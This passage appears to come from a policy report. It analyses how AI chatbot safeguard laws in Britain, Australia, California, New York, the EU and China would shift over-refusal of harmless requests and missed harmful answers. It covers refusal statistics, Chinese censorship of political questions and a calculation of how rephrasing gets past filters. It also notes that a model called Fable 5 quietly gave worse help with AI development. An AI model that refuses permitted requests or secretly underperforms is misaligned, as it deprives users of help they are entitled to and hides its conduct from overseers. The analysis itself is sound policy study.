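The Chinese government wants chatbots to refuse to discuss the 1989 Tiananmen killings, so such a refusal is not a false positive under its rules, even though it deprives the user of true and important information. Most of Pan and Xu's 145 questions are also ones the government wants refused, and Ablove and colleagues chose their 80 because they expected services to censor them. A model that refused all of Pan and Xu's sensitive questions and answered every harmless one would make no errors by the government's criteria. DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate is therefore not comparable with the standard's 5% limit, or with the over-refusal rates of Western models on harmless prompts.

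Refusing to name the country's leader is different, since the standard expects models to answer questions about China's political system. Pan and Xu describe a similar case, in which DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because rock inscriptions nearby praise Mao Zedong. Both refusals are errors by the standard's own test, and both involve harmless questions close to sensitive material, where the theory predicts errors. But these are individual examples, so they don't show how often such errors happen.

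Diverted answers about other countries are harder to classify. The Interim Measures do not require a chatbot to praise Chinese foreign policy when someone asks about Australia, and such an answer fails the user. But officials may be content with it, and a company takes less risk by leaving the behaviour alone than by loosening the chatbot's training.

Pan and Xu's 30 less sensitive questions are the best available starting point for measuring over-refusal under Chinese law, because they checked that Baidu's censored search engine returned information on each subject. If a search engine under the same government may show the information, a chatbot that withholds it is probably more cautious than the law requires. But 30 questions are too few for a precise estimate, and several concern party leaders, whose names filters treat as sensitive. Researchers could write several hundred questions on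 the standard's 13 subjects, keep those that Baidu's search engine answers, and ask the consumer services each one several times. They would also need to check the answers for accuracy and relevance.

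## Laws requiring AI safeguards and what the filter evidence predicts for them

Of the laws and bills on AI safeguards described below, only China's rules limit how often a chatbot may refuse harmless questions. The others require a provider to prevent certain content, keep a safety protocol, or publish a plan for avoiding catastrophes. Each kind of requirement gives the provider different reasons to refuse.

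### Current laws by design

Britain is moving towards a duty, backed by fines, to prevent illegal content. Its Online Safety Act of 2023 requires platforms and search engines to have systems for dealing with illegal content. The regulator Ofcom's guide *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that the act does not cover chatbots that let people interact only with the chatbot itself, do not search multiple websites and cannot generate pornography.

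The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law in April, lets ministers close this gap by regulation. They can extend the illegal-content duties to any internet service capable of generating AI content, exempt some kinds of service, and let Ofcom demand information and issue fines. The maximum fine is 10% of global revenue, according to *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws*, a commentary by the law firm Stephenson Harwood. The act imposes no new duties on chatbots until ministers make these regulations. Ministers must report on their progress by 31 December 2026 unless they lay draft regulations before Parliament first.

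The House of Lords wanted a much harsher rule, and on 18 March 2026 it voted to make it a crime to develop or supply a chatbot that produces certain content, according to RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots*. Baroness Kidron, who campaigns for children's safety online, proposed an offence with a maximum sentence of five years in prison, as set out in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2026). The government preferred to extend the Online Safety Act and offered the progress report as a concession. Kidron called that "process not action" in the April debate, which Parallel Parliament also reproduces. The final act does create offences for AI tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material. These apply to companies as well as individuals, according to Osborne Clarke's *Tandem laws expand UK online safety regime* (2026).

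Australia has gone further on chatbots and children. In September 2025 its online safety regulator introduced rules for services including chatbots that encourage suicide or hold sexually explicit conversations, according to The Star's *AI chatbots are ‘clear danger’ to kids, Australian watchdog says* (2025). On 28 October 2026 the lower house passed a bill that would expand the list of harms services must address to include chatbots that simulate emotional intimacy and foster a child's dependence. It is unclear whether the Senate will pass the bill because the opposition has said it will vote against it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Chatbot Emotional Intimacy Ban Bill Passes House* (2026), a blog post relaying the Guardian. Telecompaper's *Australia tightens digital safety rules with new AI chatbot restrictions* notes that children could still use chatbots under the bill.

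California's SB 243 bars a companion chatbot from engaging with users unless its operator keeps a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 243 (Companion Chatbots 2025)* (2025). The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also take "reasonable measures" against sexually explicit images. New York's law on AI companions requires platforms to identify when a user expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm, according to Privacy + Security Academy's *AI Chatbots and the Future of Online Safety* (2025). In the US Congress, the proposed SAFE KIDS Act would require chatbot providers to assess risks to children before launch and adopt safeguards against harms such as self-harm, according to *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots*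 (2026) from Senator Curtis's office.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address catastrophes instead. They require large developers of the most capable models to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but let them choose their own safeguards.

The EU AI Act falls between a framework law and a duty to prevent harm. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic risks". One way to comply is to follow a voluntary code of practice, which includes writing a safety framework. The code lists output filters and trained refusals as examples of safeguards but doesn't require either for every model.

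| Design | Law | Status in early December 2026 | Main sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent prohibited content | Online Safety Act power over AI services (UK) | Power in force, but no duty in the act itself | Up to 10% of global revenue |
| Keep a protocol or take reasonable measures | SB 243 (California) | In force | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| Stay within limits on both errors | GB/T 45654-2025 (China) | In force, formally voluntary | Trouble registering the service |
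| Publish a safety framework | SB 53 (California) | In force | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Publish a safety framework | RAISE Act (New York) | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Reduce systemic risks | EU AI Act | Fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### From hosting posts to generating answers

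Lauro Fava of the law firm Pinsent Masons expects that applying the Online Safety Act to chatbots would require tailored rules. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots* (2025), from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, says the same about applying age-check laws, which legislators wrote for platforms. Findings about platform filters also need adjustment before they are applied to chatbots, and the differences between platforms and chatbots do not all change the prediction in the same direction.

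A chatbot that refuses a request fails its own customer, while a platform that deletes one comment loases almost nothing. The chatbot provider's loss from a wrongful block (B) is therefore larger relative to the expected penalty for a miss (L). This raises the threshold B/(B + L), so the provider should refuse only when it is more certain. Anthropic's repair of its biology classifier within about two months fits this. Over-refusal should be lower than over-removal, especially for customers who pay a lot or can easily switch to a competitor.

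A user whose harmless question is refused notices at once and can rephrase it. Suppose 1,000 people each ask a harmless question, a filter wrongly refuses a random 10% of wordings, and everyone it refuses rephrases once. The filter refuses 110 of 1,100 requests, or 10%, but only 10 people (1%) end up without an answer. The refusal rate per request can therefore overstate the harm to users.

Rephrasing also helps people who want prohibited content. If a filter has a 90% chance of blocking each attempt, independently of the others, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real attempts aren't independent, and a provider can suspend a persistent user, but filters should still miss more harm than single-prompt tests suggest. Easy rephrasing also means each wrongful refusal hurts the provider less, which partly offsets the customer effect. Users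 can't react to a refusal they don't notice, as when Fable 5 quietly gave worse help with AI development.

**Conversations are private.** Researchers could copy Facebook comments before they disappeared, but they can't collect a random sample of other people's chatbot requests. They can send their own prompts, which is easier than testing a platform. These tests show exactly which of the chosen prompts a model refuses, but not how often ordinary users ask similar questions. Privacy also means that no bystander can report a harmful answer, so a law based on complaints, like NetzDG, would miss most harmful answers. Legislators are therefore more likely to require prevention, which has to be automated at this scale.

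**AI providers often have no known item to match and no ruling to follow.** According to *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* (Murray, 2026), new British codes for platforms recommend matching to find known images of child sexual abuse and other technology to detect previously unidentified ones. An AI system's outputs are mostly new, so its provider needs classifiers. Most prompts have also never been ruled on by a court or authority, whereas a removal order under the terrorism regulation concerns an item that an authority has already judged. Both differences make the provider less sure of each decision and should increase both over-refusal and missed harm.

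**The worst harm from an AI system may be far graver than the harm from a post.** Detailed help with a biological weapon could contribute to many deaths. This raises L, but it also makes caution more valuable to society, so a provider may refuse many lawful requests without refusing more than is good for society. That argument does not extend to requests for political flyers or questions about history.

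**One model serves many countries.** A provider can vary a separate classifier by country, much as social networks blocked some posts only in Germany under NetzDG, but a refusal trained into the model applies everywhere the model is used. Ablove and colleagues found that Chinese services blocked the same questions for users abroad. A strict law in one large market could therefore increase refusals in countries that never passed it. If it did, the usual research method of comparing with an unregulated country would underestimate the law's effect.

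### What a duty to prevent content would do

If Britain uses its new power, refusals of lawful requests will probably rise on subjects close to the illegal ones. In Fiala and Husovec's maze game, players who risked a penalty only for missing unlawful items mostly erred by removing lawful ones. Anthropic also accepted more false flags after the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5. Both cases support the prediction that refusals will rise, but neither gives a reliable estimate of how much. None of the NetzDG studies measured whether that law increased over-removal.

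The increase should be smaller than a maximum fine of 10% of revenue suggests. The Online Safety Act requires "systems and processes" (Woodhouse, 2026, *The Online Safety Act*, parliamentary briefing), so one bad answer is unlikely to bring the full fine. Kidron's criminal offence would have put individuals at risk of prison, and they would presumably have demanded a much lower threshold.

Laws requiring AI safeguards should reduce the number of harmful answers given to users who ask plainly, but they will have less effect on determined users, who can rephrase. The evidence from NetzDG partly supports this, since moderately hateful tweets became rarer while the number of very hateful ones hardly changed. At a hearing of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *The Online Safety Act* (2026) inquiry, the chair cited an Ofcom report that found no significant change in children's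 exposure to harmful content nine months after the Act's children's duties took effect. Nine months is a short time, but the report is a reason not to assume that a duty works just because companies have adopted measures.

AI providers will probably report low error rates, and this prediction has better support than the others. A provider can measure its errors against its own broad rules instead of the law, as platforms that report under the DSA can. Anthropic already does this when it excludes dual-use requests from its false positives.

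British regulations could make these figures easier to check. Ministers may give Ofcom power to demand information from AI services, and may extend the Online Safety Act's duties on complaints and freedom of expression to those services. But access to information would not be enough, since auditors under the DSA had platforms' internal data and still mostly checked procedures and records. To estimate over-refusal, Ofcom would have to draw a random sample of refused requests, remove personal details and have independent reviewers judge whether each should have been refused.

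### What protocols and reasonable measures would do

SB 243 should cause less over-refusal than a content duty, because the operator can answer and add a referral to a helpline instead of refusing. The closest precedent is YouTube's Content ID, where most wrong claims diverted advertising revenue but left the video online. Helpline notices may similarly appear on many harmless conversations. The analogy is only suggestive, because a rightholder profits from a claim, while a chatbot operator gains only legal safety from a notice.

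Harm is more likely to go unprevented, because an operator can have a written protocol that works badly. The special protections for minors apply only if the operator knows a user's age, which gives it a reason not to find out. Anyone injured by a violation can sue, which puts some pressure on operators, but the law gives no comparable claim to a user whose harmless request the chatbot refused.

From July 2027, operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued and describe their protocols. The number of referrals will be almost useless as a measure of quality, because it will rise if more people use the chatbot, if more of them are in crisis, or if the classifier wrongly flags more users. Facebook's count of NetzDG complaints similarly probably depended mostly on how easy it was to complain.

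An earlier version of SB 243 would have produced better evidence. It would have required operators to report how often suicidal thoughts came up, including when the chatbot had prompted them, and to undergo regular outside audits, according to an analysis for the California Assembly. Legislators later replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters because of this and other changes, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature. Outsiders can still test the chatbots with invented users, and these tests are likely to provide the best public evidence about the law.

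### What limits on both errors would do

Of the four designs, numerical limits on both kinds of error should restrain over-refusal the most on whatever the test covers. When wrongful removals were penalized in the maze game, players made fewer of them but left up more unlawful items. A provider facing both limits cannot comply just by lowering its threshold. It has to improve its filter or, if it writes its own test, as in China, choose easier questions.

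Over-refusal will persist in forms the test does not measure, such as when Chinese chatbots gave false answers or changed the subject instead of refusing. A test made up of plainly worded questions will also miss harmful answers that the model gives to disguised requests.

Almost every registered provider will probably report a pass. A 5% limit on 300 questions is a poor measure of how models handle real traffic, and providers have a strong incentive to adjust their models until they meet it. The design is still the easiest of the four to audit, because a regulator can ask the questions itself. If the regulator kept its questions secret, changed them often and published the results, outsiders could compare models fairly well. No study has yet measured refusals before and after China's limit took effect, so even the main prediction deserves only moderate confidence.

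### What published frameworks would do

SB 53 and the RAISE Act should have little effect on most people's requests. They concern catastrophic risks, so any additional refusals will be concentrated in subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. Anthropic's experience shows that refusals could be common in those subjects. Fable 5 at first blocked almost all biology questions, although no law set that threshold. It will be hard to tell how many refusals the laws caused, because developers already fear catastrophic misuse and would refuse some requests anyway.

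A framework law may also make developers' promises vaguer, because a company that risks a fine for breaking its own plan has a reason to promise less. YouTube, for example, would have done better in its DSA audit if it had set a looser deadline for statements of reasons. This effect is plausible but far from certain, since some developers may instead use a demanding framework to attract customers.

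Measuring whether the laws prevent catastrophes is even harder. A year without an attack is weak evidence when attacks are rare anyway. Published accounts of safety tests and incidents would help, but neither law requires a developer to publish its over-refusal rate, and readers can't easily verify what a developer writes about its safeguards. In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists independent verification of safety claims among the gaps it sees in AI regulation.

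The AI Act is likely to cause somewhat more over-refusal in high-risk subjects than the two American laws, though nobody has tested that comparison. The European Commission can evaluate models itself, and the Act's duty to reduce risks puts more pressure on providers than a duty to publish.

### A novelist, a nurse and a person in crisis

Three people might send a chatbot almost identical first messages asking how dangerous an overdose of a common painkiller is. One is writing a novel in which a character attempts suicide, another is a nurse who wants to know which symptoms to watch for, and the third is thinking of taking the tablets. The novelist can manage without being told a dose, but the nurse may need exact clinical information. The person in crisis needs a response that keeps them talking and directs them to help.

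Suppose 1,000 people ask this question and 50 of them are in crisis. A classifier flags 45 of those 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950. Of the 140 people it flags, 32% are in crisis. Among the 860 it does not flag, five (0.6%) are in crisis.

What the operator does next depends on the law. Suppose an unnecessary helpline notice costs it one cent in annoyance, a wrongful refusal costs it 50 cents in lost business, and an unsafe answer to someone in crisis carries an expected liability of $10, for instance a 1% chance of having to pay SB 243's $1,000. A notice is then worthwhile under the threshold formula when the chance of a crisis is above 0.1%, and a refusal when it is above 4.8%.

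| What the courts require | What the operator does | Wrongful refusals |
|---|---|---|
| A helpline notice is enough | Answers all 1,000 with a notice | 0 |
| The operator must withhold the information | Refuses the 140 flagged people | 95 |
| The same, with an expected liability of $1,000 | Refuses all 1,000 | 950 |

The last row could apply if the operator feared a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying $1 million over a death. SB 243 allows actual damages above $1,000, so a few large awards could change operators' behaviour much more than the statutory minimum. Which row is right is unclear from the law's text. It requires a protocol to prevent self-harm content, "including, but not limited to" a referral, which courts could read as requiring a notice or as requiring silence on the subject.

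SB 243 may not treat the nurse's chatbot as a companion, because it exempts bots used only for purposes such as internal research or a business's operations. That exemption could cover a hospital's own tool, but a general chatbot that forms a relationship with its users would have a weaker claim to it. Britain's new power covers illegal content, and Stephenson Harwood notes that chatbots can generate dangerous self-harm material that is not illegal. Encouraging suicide is a crime in England, but the offence requires intent, which is hard to attribute to a model. A factual answer to the nurse would be lawful, so refusing to give one would be over-refusal. Under a test like China's, the result would depend on whether the bank of questions a model should answer included one like the nurse's. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would not affect any of the three cases, because a single overdose does not meet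 their definition of a catastrophe.

The threshold formula treats refusing a person in crisis as safe, but a bare refusal may end the conversation and send that person to a worse source. Unlike an upload filter, a chatbot can ask a question before it decides. It could ask whether the user is safe, help the novelist with the scene without giving a dose, and reserve clinical detail for professionals whose status the provider has checked. Some people in crisis would lie, and checking professionals takes effort. Still, a regulator that counts only refusals would score this approach badly even if it helped all three users.

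### Child safety and free expression

The main argument for mandates is that many children already use these systems. Eight in ten children in the UK use AI chatbots, compared with two thirds of adults, according to Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026). In the Lords, Lord Clement-Jones cited the death of Sewell Setzer, a child he said a companion chatbot had encouraged to kill himself (Parallel Parliament). Supporters also point to a gap in existing law. Another peer called it "quite staggering" that AI providers need not assess whether their systems can generate child abuse material (Parallel Parliament, *Crime and Policing Bill Debate*).

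Opponents reply that legislators are repeating mistakes they made with social media. *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026), from the American think tank ITIF, argues that bans and age verification deprive children of benefits without targeting the risks. This is a good objection to shutting children out, but it does not apply to a narrower duty such as SB 243's referral protocol. Ofcom's finding on children's exposure is a more general challenge, because it concerns whether safety duties work at all. It is a reason to set a measurable goal and check whether it is met, but not to leave some chatbots outside rules that already cover others.

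The free-expression case against these laws is that they would cause collateral censorship. A provider threatened with penalties will refuse lawful requests, users will have no practical way to appeal, and outsiders will not see what was refused. One reason to take this seriously is that models in the Oversight Board's test often refused to criticise authorities in restrictive places, even though no local law applied. A vague legal duty could make companies even more cautious.

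iTnews' *eSafety rejects warning of internet bill chilling free speech* reports that Australia's online safety regulator answered a similar warning about the country's internet legislation by arguing that companies depend on engagement for their income. This argument is stronger for chatbots than for platforms, because a chatbot provider that refuses a request disappoints its own customer. It is weaker for people who bring in little money or whose requests look risky. Even Fable 5's paying biology users waited about two months for a better classifier.

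Another reply to the free-expression objection is that companies already refuse lawful requests for their own reasons, so having no law does not guarantee free expression. A law could reduce refusals if it penalised wrongful refusals as well as failures to block harmful content. China shows that a legal limit on wrongful refusals is workable, but also that a government can combine it with a list of forbidden political subjects. The objection is weakest against a duty to block images of child sexual abuse, which have very few lawful uses, and strongest against duties covering broad categories such as "harmful" political content. Duties covering self-harm fall between the two, because a novelist, a nurse or someone in danger might write the same sentence.
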